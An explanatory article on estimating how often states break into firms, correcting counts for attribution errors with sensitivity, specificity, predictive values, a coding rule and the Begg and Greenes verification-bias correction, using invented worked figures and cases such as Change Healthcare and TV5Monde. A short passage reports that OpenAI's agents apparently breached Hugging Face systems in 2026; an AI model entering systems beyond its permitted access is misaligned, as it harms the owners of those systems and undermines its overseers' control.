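# Correcting estimates of state intrusion rates for errors in attribution

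## Why a count of intrusions labelled as state work can be wrong

In computer security, attribution is a judgement about who carried out an intrusion. Companies, security firms and governments make these judgements from the evidence attackers leave. Counts of state intrusions into firms rely on these judgements, some of which are wrong, so the counts can be wrong too. In the well-documented 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that passes claims and payments between pharmacies, doctors and insurers, the judgement changed within a week.

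On 22 February 2024, UnitedHealth Group told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, that it had found an intruder the day before in some systems of its subsidiary Change Healthcare. Its *Form 8-K* (2024), the form on which listed US companies report important events, described the intruder as "a suspected nation-state associated cyber security threat actor". The company named no country and gave no evidence. Arghire quoted the company's wording in full in *State-Sponsored Group Blamed for Change Healthcare Breach*, but the headline omits "suspected".

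On 26 February, Reuters reported that the attackers were BlackCat, also known as ALPHV, a ransomware group (one that encrypts a victim's files and demands money to release them). Two days later, the group listed Change Healthcare on the website where it names its victims, claimed to have taken six terabytes of data, and then removed the post, according to The Record's *Change Healthcare confirms Blackcat/AlphV behind ransomware attack*. CRN's *UnitedHealth Confirms Cybercrime Was Motive In Change Healthcare Cyberattack* describes how UnitedHealth changed its account in stages. In its annual report of 28 February, the company wrote that it believed "cybercrime threat actors" were responsible. On 29 February, it told reporters that the attacker "has represented itself to us as ALPHV/Blackcat". It did not correct its original filing until 8 March, when it submitted the amendment that appears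 in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-02-22 UNITEDHEALTH GROUP INC Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). The amendment replaces the suspected state with "cybercrime threat actors" and does not explain the change.

Someone listing state intrusions on 27 February would have had good reason to include Change Healthcare, but would have had to remove it by 1 March. Someone who worked from the original filing and missed the amendment would still have it on the list.

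The criminal label has much better support than the state label ever had, though part of that support is the attackers' own account of who they were. On 1 May 2024, UnitedHealth's chief executive was still careful in his wording when he told Congress of "a cybercriminal calling themselves ALPHV or BlackCat" (Witty, 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). He also said that he had decided to pay a ransom, which fits a criminal motive. The Record noted that researchers describe BlackCat as Russian-speaking and have not linked it to any government. Three men from the cybersecurity industry have since pleaded guilty to conspiring in BlackCat attacks, but the pleas do not establish who was inside Change Healthcare, because those attacks took place between April and November 2023 against other victims (TechTarget, *Former ransomware negotiator pleads guilty to BlackCat conspiracy*).

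One wrong label matters little, but it matters more when many go into a base rate, which is how often an event happens in a defined group over a defined time. Here, the rate is the number of successful state intrusions per firm per year. The files that hold a trained model are worth stealing, so an AI developer has to decide how capable an attacker to prepare for. The rate at which states get into comparable firms gives it a first estimate of its own risk, which it can adjust for its own circumstances.

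### Two ways to get a label wrong

In the Change Healthcare case, the company mistook criminals for a state. False state labels like this one raise the count of state intrusions. Analysts can also mistake a state for criminals and record its intrusion as criminal, and these missed state intrusions lower the count.

Attackers can cause either mistake on purpose. According to *Chasing the Shadows*, a study of automated attribution, attribution cannot always be certain because the judgement is probabilistic and because sophisticated attackers plant false flags, evidence meant to implicate somebody else. In *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises*, Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015) used data from a hacking contest at the DEFCON conference, where the true attackers were known. They trained several kinds of classifier to identify who was behind each attack, and found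 that deceptive activity accounted for most of the misclassified samples. Deception can therefore be the main source of error even for a method trained on known culprits. But a contest is very different from an espionage operation, so the result is only weak evidence of how often deception fools real analysts.

Many attribution errors don't affect a count of state intrusions. The count changes only when a state intrusion is labelled criminal or a criminal one is labelled state. *Chasing the Shadows* (2024) describes a model that names the group behind an attack, with a precision of about 74% when allowed three guesses. A wrong guess may only replace one state's group with another's, in which case the intrusion is still correctly counted as state work. The error rate for naming groups therefore can't be used as the error rate for telling state intrusions from criminal ones.

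Known corrections are likely to contain more false state labels than missed state intrusions, regardless of which error is actually more common. BlackCat advertised its attack on Change Healthcare and wanted the victim to know whom to pay, whereas a state team that passes for a criminal gang has every reason to keep quiet. We therefore can't conclude from Change Healthcare that false state labels are the more common error.

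### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

In medicine, a cheap test sorts patients into ill and healthy, and a more reliable examination, the gold standard, shows how often the test was wrong. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard measures. They also apply to attribution if the analyst's judgement is treated as the test and "state" as the positive result.

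Sensitivity is the share of true state intrusions that analysts label state. Specificity is the share of true criminal intrusions that they label criminal. Predictive value instead starts from the label, and is the probability that an intrusion with that label truly belongs to that class. In medicine, the value for the state label would be called the positive predictive value, and the value for the criminal label the negative predictive value.

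A sensitivity analysis means changing the assumptions of a calculation to see how much its result changes. Despite the shared word, it is unrelated to the sensitivity of a test or an analyst, and one can run it on a calculation that involves no test.

Suppose that somebody watches 100 large technology firms for five years and learns of 350 intrusions. Analysts have attributed 200 of these, labelling 60 as state work and 140 as criminal. The other 150 have no attribution and need separate treatment. The labelled share, which is the fraction of attributed intrusions labelled as state work, is 60 out of 200, or 30%. Suppose also that the analysts have a sensitivity of 0.80, so they recognise four in five state intrusions, and a specificity of 0.95, so they mistake one in twenty criminal intrusions for state work.

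The two error rates are invented, like the other figures. No published study appears to measure how often analysts confuse states with criminals. Such a study would be difficult because, as Nunes and colleagues note, researchers seldom have the ground truth about who was responsible for an attack. For most intrusions, they have no test comparable to the biopsy a urologist can order.

With those error rates, about 67 of the 200 attributed intrusions are truly state work. They fall into the four cells like this:

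| Invented example | Truly state | Truly criminal | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelled state | 53 | 7 | 60 |
| Labelled criminal | 13 | 127 | 140 |
| Total | 67 | 133 | 200 |

The cells are rounded (the 53 is 53⅓ and the 13 is 13⅓), so the two middle columns are each out by one. Getting from 60 to 67 takes a correction formula, which comes later, but anyone can check the answer by working forwards from 67 state intrusions. The analysts recognise 80% of them, about 53, and miss about 13. They also wrongly label 5% of the 133 criminal intrusions as state work, about 7. The 53 and the 7 add up to the 60 state labels in the data. These are averages, and the counts in a real set of 200 cases would vary around them.

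The columns of the table give the sensitivity, 53 out of 67 or 80%, and the specificity, 127 out of 133 or 95%. The rows give the predictive values. Of the 60 intrusions labelled state, 53 really are, so the predictive value of a state label is 89%. Of the 140 labelled criminal, 127 really are, so the predictive value of a criminal label is about 90%, and nearly one in ten intrusions with that label is state work.

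The 80% and the 89% are easy to confuse because both describe how well the state label works. Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025) warn against this confusion in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, using the example of an HIV test with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 98.5%. In a general population where 0.24% of people carry the virus, a person who tests positive has only a 13.7% chance of being infected. In a group where 23.1% carry it, the chance is 95.2%. The test's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, but the second group has far fewer uninfected people to produce false positives for each infected person.

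The predictive value of a state label also depends on how many of the intrusions are state work. If only 20 of the 200 invented intrusions were state work, the same analysts would correctly label 16 of them but also mislabel 9 criminal ones as state work, and the predictive value of a state label would fall from 89% to 64%. A predictive value calculated from one collection of intrusions, say from defence contractors whom states attack constantly, should not be applied to a collection with a different mix. Sensitivity and specificity tend to vary less between collections. Monaghan and colleagues treat them as stable properties of a test, but grant that in practice they too can shift with the population.

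### How far the errors cancel

In the invented example, the analysts get 20 of the 200 labels wrong, but their count of state intrusions is only about 7 too low. The 13 missed state intrusions lower the count and the 7 false state labels partly offset them, so the analysts count 60 state intrusions when there were 67.

This makes it risky to correct for only one kind of error. Suppose a reader learns that 89% of the state labels are right and removes the 7 false ones. The estimate drops from 60 to 53, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected count, because the reader hasn't added back the state intrusions that were mislabelled as criminal.

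Sometimes the errors cancel completely. In a scenario from *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020), an imperfect classifier reports 1,000 positive cases, which is the correct number, because the false positives and false negatives are equal in number by chance. The paper still treats plain counting as a flawed method, since the errors may not cancel in the next sample. The table below keeps the invented analysts the same and changes only how many of the 200 intrusions are state work.

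| Truly state | State cases labelled state | Criminal cases labelled state | All state labels |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| 40 | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| 67 | 53 | 7 | 60 |
| 100 | 80 | 5 | 85 |

The raw count is 25% too high when there are 20 true state intrusions and 15% too low when there are 100. When there are 40, the count is correct, but 8 of the 40 cases on the list are not state intrusions, which would matter to anyone using the list to study how states operate.

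The crossing point is no accident of the numbers chosen. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives it for any classifier with fixed error rates. Counting labels is right on average at a single true share,

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity),

and biased at every other. For the invented analysts this is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. The reasoning behind it is simple enough. They miss one state intrusion in five and mislabel one criminal intrusion in twenty, so the two kinds of error balance when there are four criminal intrusions for every state one. If criminals make up more of the total than that, false state labels win and the raw count is too high. If they make up less, it is too low.

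Raw counts therefore understate change. If the true number of state intrusions doubled from 20 to 40 in the next period while the total stayed at 200, the number of state labels would rise by only 60%, from 25 to 40.

The bias can be far larger than any in the table when specificity is poor. Monaghan and colleagues use real data from a screening measure for prostate cancer, in which 499 of 2,162 men had clinically significant disease. At the chosen cut-off, the measure detected 489 of the 499, a sensitivity of 98%, but it also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without such disease. Counting positive results would therefore have given 1,889 cases, almost four times the true number.

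An analyst cannot tell from the 60 state labels alone which situation applies. If the two invented error rates were swapped, so that sensitivity was 0.95 and specificity 0.80, the same 60 labels would come from only about 27 true state intrusions. The analysts would recognise 25 of those and wrongly add 35 of the 173 criminal ones. Watching 100 firms for five years gives 500 firm-years, so the raw count of 60 gives a base rate of 0.12 state intrusions per firm per year, leaving aside the unattributed cases. Correcting for the original error rates changes that to 0.13, and correcting for the swapped ones changes it to 0.05.

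## Deciding what counts as a state intrusion and drawing up the list

The invented example began with 60 state labels, but someone else reading the same reports might arrive at a different number. The count depends on what the analyst means by "state", which events belong on the list, whether a campaign against twelve firms is one intrusion or twelve, and on what date the analyst reads the labels. Any of these choices can change the count by more than the correction from 60 to 67 did. The correction can't make up for leaving them open, because a labelling error is a departure from the true class, which somebody has to define first.

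### Whom an attribution names

An attribution can name a machine, the person at the keyboard, or the party ultimately responsible. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* illustrates the difference with an imaginary attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George has taken it over and is controlling it from Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, whose head, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Two weeks earlier, Ivan mentioned to Sergey over dinner that some activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco was causing him problems, but they did not talk about hacking.

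One investigator could trace the intrusion to a computer in Arkansas, another to a Chinese man in Greece and a third to a Russian gang, and all three would be right. Whether it counts as Russian state work depends on how one interprets the dinner. Lin grants that every attribution carries some factual uncertainty, but he thinks that naming the responsible party also raises major legal, policy and political questions.

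Labeling an intrusion as a state's is a claim about who was responsible, and much of the published evidence doesn't address that. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by the University of Heidelberg, collects public reports of incidents and of who blamed whom for them. According to EuRepoC's *Glossary*, a technical attribution, which rests on forensic traces, may cover only how the attackers worked and not who was responsible, for instance when somebody has hired the hackers. A coder who reads "Chinese operator" in such a report and records "China" has mistaken a finding about the operator for one about a government.

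### Ordered, supported or moonlighting

Even when the people behind an intrusion are identified, their ties to a state vary. CISA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and more than 20 partner agencies, describes groups with different ties to the Russian state, though all present themselves as patriotic volunteers. The agencies believe that a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, probably supported the founding of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn in 2022 and probably funded its attack tools. By late September 2024, the group's administrators were dissatisfied with the GRU's money and support. They joined an administrator from another group to set up Z-Pentest, which uses the same methods without GRU involvement. Members of a newer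 group, Sector16, may have received indirect state support in exchange for particular operations.

Counting every attack by a state-supported group would mean including those by Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, leaving out those by Z-Pentest despite the groups' shared membership, and guessing about those by Sector16. If the list were limited to attacks that a state ordered, there would be little basis for including any of them.

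State employees also break into firms for their own profit. In Lin's terms, the person at the keyboard then works for a state, but the state is not the party behind the attack. A state can also be behind an attack carried out by people it doesn't employ. Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp report in *2024 Cyber Activity Balance* that the FBI found that Unit 29155 of the GRU gives tasks to cybercriminals.

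A ransom demand doesn't settle whether an intrusion was a state operation. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) reports that Chinese state-linked hackers appear to be using ransomware to disguise or end operations, as well as to earn side income. Warlock, a ransomware group that emerged in 2025, exploited two undisclosed flaws in SharePoint servers when only two other groups, both linked to the Chinese state, were known to be using them. Analysts suspect a connection, partly because Warlock's work is so professional.

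Lin advises choosing the kind of attribution that suits the decision. A government considering sanctions needs to know whether another government was responsible, which favours a narrow definition. An AI developer wants to know how capable an attacker to prepare for, which favours a wide definition, because a group that a state trains, pays or equips is dangerous whoever picked the target. The case for including moonlighters is weaker, because although they may bring a state's tools, a thief who wants a ransom may have no use for a trained model. Under the working rule below, moonlighters are left out when there is evidence of private profit, and a state's hackers are otherwise presumed to have been working for the state.

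### How EuRepoC codes the attacker

The EuRepoC codebook (2023) assigns an initiator code to each kind of attacker: 0 for unknown, 1 for a state, 2 for a non-state actor with suggested state affiliation, 3 for a non-state group, 4 for an individual hacker and 5 for anyone else. Code 3 has subcodes for criminals, hacktivists (hackers with a political cause) and others. Code 2 has one subcode, 2.1, for groups widely believed to have state ties that nobody has cited in the case at hand.

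Subcode 2.1 is the awkward one because a report can leave out the state for different reasons. A report that blames Lazarus, a North Korean state-sponsored group, without mentioning North Korea seems to belong there. Its author may have omitted the country because every specialist knows the connection, or because nobody could tell whom the group was working for in that intrusion.

Anyone could use EuRepoC's data files to count the real incidents under each code. The figures below divide up the example's 200 attributed intrusions and, like the rest of the example, are invented.

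| Initiator code | Meaning | Intrusions (invented) |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 | State | 31 |
| 2 | Non-state actor, state affiliation suggested in this case | 19 |
| 2.1 | Group widely held to be state-affiliated, not invoked in this case | 10 |
| 3.4 | Criminals | 140 |

A narrow rule that counts only code 1 gives 31 state intrusions, or 0.062 per firm per year over the 500 firm-years. Adding code 2 gives 50, or 0.10. A wide rule that also counts subcode 2.1 gives 60, or 0.12, as in the original example. The widest rule therefore gives almost twice the rate of the narrowest from the same evidence.

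The choice of rule also changes what counts as a mistake. If a state-supported gang breaks into a firm and analysts label the intrusion criminal, they have missed a state intrusion under the wide rule but made no error under the narrow one. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on the rule, and an estimate of either made under one rule should not be used in a calculation based on another.

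These codes do not isolate the attacks that a state ordered. EuRepoC has a separate indicator that rates state responsibility as none or negligent, indirect, or direct. The indirect value covers both officials who order outsiders to carry out an attack and officials who knowingly tolerate one or give it ideological support. A reader has to go back to the original reports to separate these cases.

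Another set of codes records the basis of an attribution, such as an assessment by the victim, a security company or a government, or the attacker's own confirmation. One code marks the attribution as contested but does not indicate which side is right, so a contested case still has to be classified.

EuRepoC also stores attributions in two ways. Its dashboard uses "settled attributions", which give each incident a clear attacker and victim, whereas its *Attribution Tracker* counts every attribution. The downloadable attribution file spreads the attributions of one incident over several rows, linked by an identifier. A count of state intrusions needs one class per incident, which the settled attributions provide. Counting the file's rows would be a mistake, because a case like Change Healthcare could add a state row and several criminal rows for one intrusion. The full file is more useful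 for studying how much sources disagree, which later helps in estimating their error rates.

### Which intrusions get onto the list

Schulze (2022), one of the researchers who launched EuRepoC, explains in *Quantifying Cyber Conflict* that they chose operations that drew a policy response, entered political debate, hit political targets or did great damage, instead of trying to collect every break-in. Under the codebook, an attack by a state qualifies whatever its target, but a criminal attack on an ordinary company generally qualifies only if it became a political issue.

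The label therefore helps to decide whether an intrusion gets onto the list. The list includes criminal intrusions that analysts mistake for state work, but it may omit state intrusions that they mistake for crime, and no later check of the list can find those. This selection also distorts the share labelled state. If the invented list had included all 60 intrusions labelled state but only half of the 140 labelled criminal, that share would have been 60 out of 130, or 46%, instead of 30%.

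The real gap could be much wider. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* contains 3,416 incidents of every kind that started between 2000 and 2024. Bund and colleagues cite the security consultancy NCC Group, which counted 5,236 ransomware attacks in 2024 alone.

The problem is smaller for some technology firms, because EuRepoC classes digital providers as critical infrastructure and includes attacks on critical infrastructure regardless of who carried them out. Other companies are in a separate category for corporate targets. Finding all the technology firms therefore requires searching both categories, and the corporate one is likely to underrepresent criminal intrusions.

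It is safer to start from the victims, as in the invented example of 100 firms, and list the intrusions before asking who was responsible. EuRepoC can supply labels for this list, but whether an intrusion is listed should not depend on whether EuRepoC includes it.

The events on the list must also be intrusions. EuRepoC leaves out failed attempts unless the attackers at least got into the network, which suits a count of successful intrusions. But it includes denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. These attacks can do harm without anyone entering the victim's systems, and they provide very little evidence about the risk that an AI developer's model will be stolen.

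### One campaign or many victims

Cyber activity can appear to rise or fall depending on whether one counts operations or targets. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of operations that EuRepoC recorded against targets in the European Union fell 15%, from 211 to 179, but the number of targets affected rose 9%, from 357 to 388. Rottinger and colleagues, who report these figures, take them as a sign that single incidents increasingly hit several organisations at once.

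The base rate is a rate per firm, so the unit has to be the victim firm. In 2025, intruders misused access tokens issued by Salesloft Drift, a business application, to breach dozens of large organisations, including Cisco and FedEx. This was one campaign, but for a firm estimating its own risk, it counts as one intrusion at each firm the attackers entered.

A firm should go on the list only if the attackers got into systems or accounts that it controls. The break-in at Miljödata, which provides data services to Swedish municipalities, affected about 200 municipalities and regions as well as Volvo North America, but that alone would not put these customers on the list.

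Victim counts are sometimes missing, probably more often for state intrusions than for criminal ones. Ransomware groups often name their victims to put pressure on them. Reports on Chinese espionage often describe a whole campaign against, for example, everyone running a vulnerable server. Rottinger and colleagues explain that EuRepoC can then record only the operation and the sectors it hit, so one row may stand for a large and unknown number of firms. A count of named victims will therefore tend to understate the state share of intrusions, even if every attribution is correct.

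Counting victims also has a statistical drawback, because the victims of one campaign usually share one attribution and their labels are right or wrong together. If 12 of the 60 invented state labels came from a single campaign, and that attribution turned out to be wrong, the count would drop to 48. The 60 victims may amount to far fewer than 60 independent judgements. The list should record the campaign next to each victim, so that whoever calculates the uncertainty can allow for this.

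### The date on which the labels are read

NoName057(16) appeared in March 2022 and became known for flooding European websites with traffic, largely with the help of volunteers. Rottinger and colleagues write that analysts and governments treated it as merely a hacktivist group in 2022 and 2023. On 9 December 2025, however, CISA and its partners published an assessment that the Center for the Study and Network Monitoring of the Youth Environment, a body established on behalf of the Kremlin, had created the group as a covert project. The centre's staff developed the group's attack software, paid for its network infrastructure, helped run its Telegram channels and selected targets.

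Anyone who accepts that assessment has to move more than three years of attacks from hacktivist to state. Most of them were floods of traffic, which would not be on a list of intrusions anyway, but a group that breaks into firms can be reclassified in the same way. A coder could also miss the change, because the advisory's title still calls these groups hacktivists. Z-Pentest's founders had GRU support in their previous group but did without it in Z-Pentest, so a group's class can depend on when the attack happened as well as on when the coder reads the sources.

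Attribution can take years. According to EuRepoC's tracker, most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, but some take 50 months or longer. Bund and colleagues describe a November 2020 intrusion into three Estonian ministries that Estonia did not officially attribute to the GRU until September 2024.

The delay probably differs between state and non-state intrusions. Attackers who claim their own intrusions do so quickly, and ransomware groups have a commercial reason to. Official and legal attributions, which often concern states, take longer. A list read soon after the events will therefore probably contain too few state labels, and some of the missing ones will be added later. This matters most for the last year or two of any period, and it can make state activity seem to decline towards the present. Bund and colleagues find that the time to attribution has been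 falling since 2020, so the effect may be shrinking, though part of the fall is due to groups that advertise their own attacks.

For a single rate over a whole period, it is usually best to read the labels at the latest available date, because they will then include the most corrections. A comparison between years requires reading every label at the same interval after the intrusion came to light, such as exactly two years. This discards later corrections but gives every year's labels the same time to be corrected.

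Other people should be able to repeat the count. EuRepoC warns that its codes for an incident may change as information emerges, so it publishes frozen versions of its data. The live table is more current, but experts have not fully reviewed it. Users should state which version they used and keep superseded labels with their dates, because withdrawn labels give some indication of how often first judgements are wrong.

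### Intruders who are neither states nor criminals

On 16 July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that it had been breached (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its later technical report. It made its role public on 21 July.

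Someone reading the labels on 18 July would have recorded an unattributed intrusion. A method that divides unattributed intrusions between states and criminals would then have put it in the wrong class. The finding of 20 July did not help a coder who could choose only "state" or "criminal", because "state" is wrong and "criminal" is also wrong if there was no malicious intent, as Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed. EuRepoC's finer scheme comes closer, with a subcode of code 3 that includes private technology companies.

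Such cases, and intrusions by hacktivists with no state behind them, need a class of their own. If they were counted as criminal, "criminal" would just mean "not a state", and the error rates would no longer measure how well analysts tell states from criminals. The two-class calculation leaves them out until there is a method for three classes.

### A working rule

The following rule reproduces the 60 state labels in the invented example. Someone with a different purpose could reasonably change the third item, as long as they do so before looking at the counts.

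1. Choose the firms and the period, then list every known successful intrusion before looking at who was responsible. Leave out failed attempts and denial-of-service attacks.
2. Count each victim firm once per campaign, and record which campaign it was. A firm is a victim only if the attackers entered systems or accounts that it controls.
3. Label an intrusion state if the attribution names a state body, someone acting with a state's orders or support, or a group widely held to be either. Make an exception if there is evidence that the attackers were working for their own profit.
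4. Label an intrusion criminal if the attribution names people acting for their own gain without a state behind them, including state employees who fall under the exception.
5. Put any other known intruder under "other", and leave an intrusion unattributed if nobody has publicly named or classed the perpetrator. Keep both groups out of the two-class calculation, but do not delete them.
6. If attributions conflict, use the one with the most published evidence, mark the case as contested and keep the rest.
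7. Read all labels on one stated date, or at one stated age, and name the version of any dataset used. Keep every earlier label with its date.

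## Estimating how often attributions are wrong

The working rule defines what a state label means, but some labels will still be wrong. The direct way to find out how many is to check labels against a verified set, a collection of cases where somebody has established the truth by other means. For intrusions, the evidence has to come from court records, released intelligence and the occasional admission of a mistake, some of which are much better checks than others.

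### Building a verified set

The evidence used to verify an attribution must be independent of the evidence used to make it. Otherwise, the comparison only measures whether analysts are consistent.

Security firms that agree on an attribution have often not reached it independently. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study of how investigators reach and publish attributions, explains that investigators link new intrusions to old ones through reused code and infrastructure. A group of firms led by Novetta tied the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to the Lazarus group, and less formal reports tied Lazarus to North Korea. When Symantec connected the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank to Lazarus, it therefore also connected the theft to North Korea. If the link between Lazarus and North Korea were wrong, both attributions to North Korea would be wrong,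 however many firms repeated them.

A rough grading by independence might look like this:

| Evidence | Independence of the first label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction after a contested trial | High | May prove who broke in without proving who sent them |
| Guilty plea | High | Covers only the intrusions the defendant admits |
| Declassified intercepts or informants' reports | High, if the agency collected them separately | Outsiders see only what the agency releases |
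| Detailed indictment | Medium | No court has tested it, and it may draw on the same security firm's work |
| Reversal by the original source | Medium to low | Same analysts, often with much of the same data |
| Attacker's own claim | Low | The attacker may be lying |
| Agreement by a second firm | Low or none | May inherit the first firm's assumptions |

A confession that contains details only the intruder could know deserves a higher grade than a boast on a website. A declassified report that gives a conclusion without evidence deserves a lower grade than the intercepts themselves.

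High-grade cases are scarce. Davis and colleagues list 19 notable cross-border attacks that began between 1986 and 2017. One, a series of intrusions at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led to a criminal trial in West Germany in 1990. Another led to the 2016 indictment of Iranian state actors for attacks on American banks, but those attacks flooded the banks with traffic and would not count as intrusions under the working rule. The list is varied but not representative, and prosecutors have had years to bring more cases since, but anyone who accepts only court-tested evidence should still expect a small set.

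Each verified case should be recorded with the label it had the day before the verifying evidence became public, so that analysts who change a label because of a conviction get no credit for agreeing with the court. Whoever judges the evidence should do so without seeing the label and should use the list's definition of a state intrusion.

### Four labels that changed

Symantec's *Bachosens* describes malware so advanced that the company's analysts initially, and wrongly, thought a state was behind it. It communicated through rarely used covert channels and turned up at a few large organisations, including an airline and a Chinese car-technology company. The analysts began to doubt their theory when they found the malware packaged with an online video game. They eventually traced it to a man they call Igor, apparently based in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. He was selling the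 car company's $1,100 diagnostic software for a few hundred dollars and had posted personal information on car forums.

According to Reuters' *Cyber Criminals Are Becoming Harder to Distinguish From State-Backed Hackers* (2017), the reversal took weeks, and the lead investigator, Jon DiMaggio, had not reported Igor to the local authorities. The criminal label therefore rests on Symantec's own work. The label is convincing for the car company, but Symantec could not explain what Igor wanted from the airline. The first label seems to have stayed inside Symantec until it published the correction. If so, a list compiled from public reports would never have contained the mistake.

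DiMaggio describes a similar error in a book excerpt reproduced in TechTarget's *Why it's difficult to attribute nation-state attacks*. Investigators first attributed the Odinaff bank thefts of 2016 to the North Koreans who had robbed other banks through the SWIFT payment network. They soon decided that the thieves were criminals using similar methods, though DiMaggio adds that no officials have established a solid attribution. Both accounts come from the same researcher, so the number of known reversals probably depends partly on who is willing to discuss mistakes.

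The attack on TV5Monde led to an error in the other direction. In April 2015, attackers took the French television network off the air for 18 hours and posted propaganda for Islamic State under the name "Cyber Caliphate". Davis and colleagues note that the target seemed to suit the jihadists' aims, which made the disguise more convincing. By June, the security firm FireEye had used the attackers' infrastructure, malware and timestamps to trace the attack to APT28, a Russian hacking group. The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) blamed the GRU for the sabotage ten years later.

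Under the working rule, the TV5Monde intrusion would first have been labelled "other", because the supposed attackers were jihadists and not criminals. This mistake would have removed a state intrusion from the two-class table, so sensitivity calculated from that table would not reflect this kind of error.

The Chaos case is less certain. Rapid7's *Muddying the Tracks* (2026) describes an intrusion from early 2026 that looked like the work of Chaos, a criminal ransomware group. The attackers contacted employees through Microsoft Teams, stole data, demanded a ransom and published the data on the Chaos website. But they apparently never encrypted any files, and they directed the victim to a ransom note that nobody could find. Rapid7 linked the intrusion to MuddyWater, a group affiliated with Iran's intelligence ministry, mainly because the malware was signed with a certificate already associated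 with MuddyWater. It also found a server and techniques that matched the group's earlier activity.

Rapid7 had only "moderate confidence" in this link, and much of its evidence depends on earlier attributions to MuddyWater. Certificates can also have several users. Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, EuRepoC's quarterly review, mention a service that supplies criminals with short-lived certificates that look legitimate. If a state group and a criminal gang used the same supplier, a shared certificate would be weak evidence of who broke in. Yet the briefing calls the link between Chaos operations and MuddyWater "established". Chaos had claimed 36 victims by late March 2026, and Rapid7's investigation of one intrusion is no reason to relabel the rest. The case should go into a verified set only if stronger evidence appears.

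A collection of reversed attributions can't produce an error rate, because it leaves out the attributions that were correct. To estimate the rate, a researcher has to choose cases by the quality of their evidence before checking whether the original attributions were right.

### Error rates from cases outside the list

Suppose someone does this for firms outside the invented list of 100 and finds 140 intrusions with good independent evidence. Of these, 40 were truly state work and 100 were truly criminal. Analysts had labelled 32 of the 40 as state and 95 of the 100 as criminal. Then

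sensitivity = 32 / 40 = 0.80

specificity = 95 / 100 = 0.95.

These are the rates that the example has used so far.

The mix of 40 and 100 in the outside set depends on which cases happened to have good evidence. Predictive values change with that mix, but sensitivity and specificity don't, because each is calculated from only one true class. The collector should therefore take only the sensitivity and specificity from the outside set.

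Even these rates apply elsewhere only if the analysts there face similar attackers and work with similar evidence. Intrusions at banks, labelled by governments, would be a poor guide to how well security firms label intrusions at software companies. With only 40 state cases, changing one label also moves the sensitivity by 2.5 percentage points.

### Why verified cases are not typical

Rid and Buchanan point out in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014) that how much anyone spends on finding the culprit often depends on the damage an intrusion causes or threatens, so the cases investigated are not a random sample. A company may ignore a seemingly harmless breach or just improve its defences. The theft of a trained model need not interrupt the developer's business, so it could easily get little attention at first.

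This selection can bias the estimated error rate in either direction. Careless attackers like Igor leave more evidence, which makes them easier both to label correctly and to verify, so a set full of them will make the estimate too low. But investigators may also return to cases because the first label looked doubtful, which would push the estimate up. A larger set doesn't remove either bias.

Whether an attribution is checked can also depend on who was blamed. Intelligence agencies may investigate an intrusion blamed on a state, whereas a victim that believes an ordinary gang robbed it may restore its systems without investigating further. The resulting error, known as verification bias, also affects studies of the blood test for prostate cancer. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors recommend a biopsy only to men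 whose result exceeds a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so little is known about how many men below it have cancer.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes devised a correction for medical tests that also works here. Suppose that, instead of using outside cases, someone checks part of the invented list itself:

| Invented list | Checked, truly state | Checked, truly criminal | Not checked | Total |
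|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelled state | 27 | 3 | 30 | 60 |
| Labelled criminal | 2 | 18 | 120 | 140 |

The naive method uses only the checked cases. It gives a sensitivity of 27 out of 29, or 93%, and a specificity of 18 out of 21, or 86%. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* calls this unadjusted approach complete case analysis.

Both rates are misleading because the checker looked at half of the intrusions labelled state but only one in seven of those labelled criminal. The state intrusions that analysts missed were all labelled criminal, so the checked cases contain too few of them, which makes the sensitivity too high. The checked cases also contain too few correctly labelled criminal intrusions, which makes the specificity too low.

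Begg and Greenes estimate how many unchecked cases have the disease from the checked cases with the same label. In the notation of *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, if *a* of the checked positives have the disease and *b* do not, the expected fraction of unchecked positives with the disease is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Here, 27 of the 30 checked state labels were right, so the method expects 27 of the 30 unchecked ones to be right too. Of the 20 checked criminal labels, 2 hid state intrusions, so it expects 12 of the 120 unchecked ones to do the same. Adding the checked and unchecked cases gives:

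| After the correction | Truly state | Truly criminal | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelled state | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Labelled criminal | 14 | 126 | 140 |
| Total | 68 | 132 | 200 |

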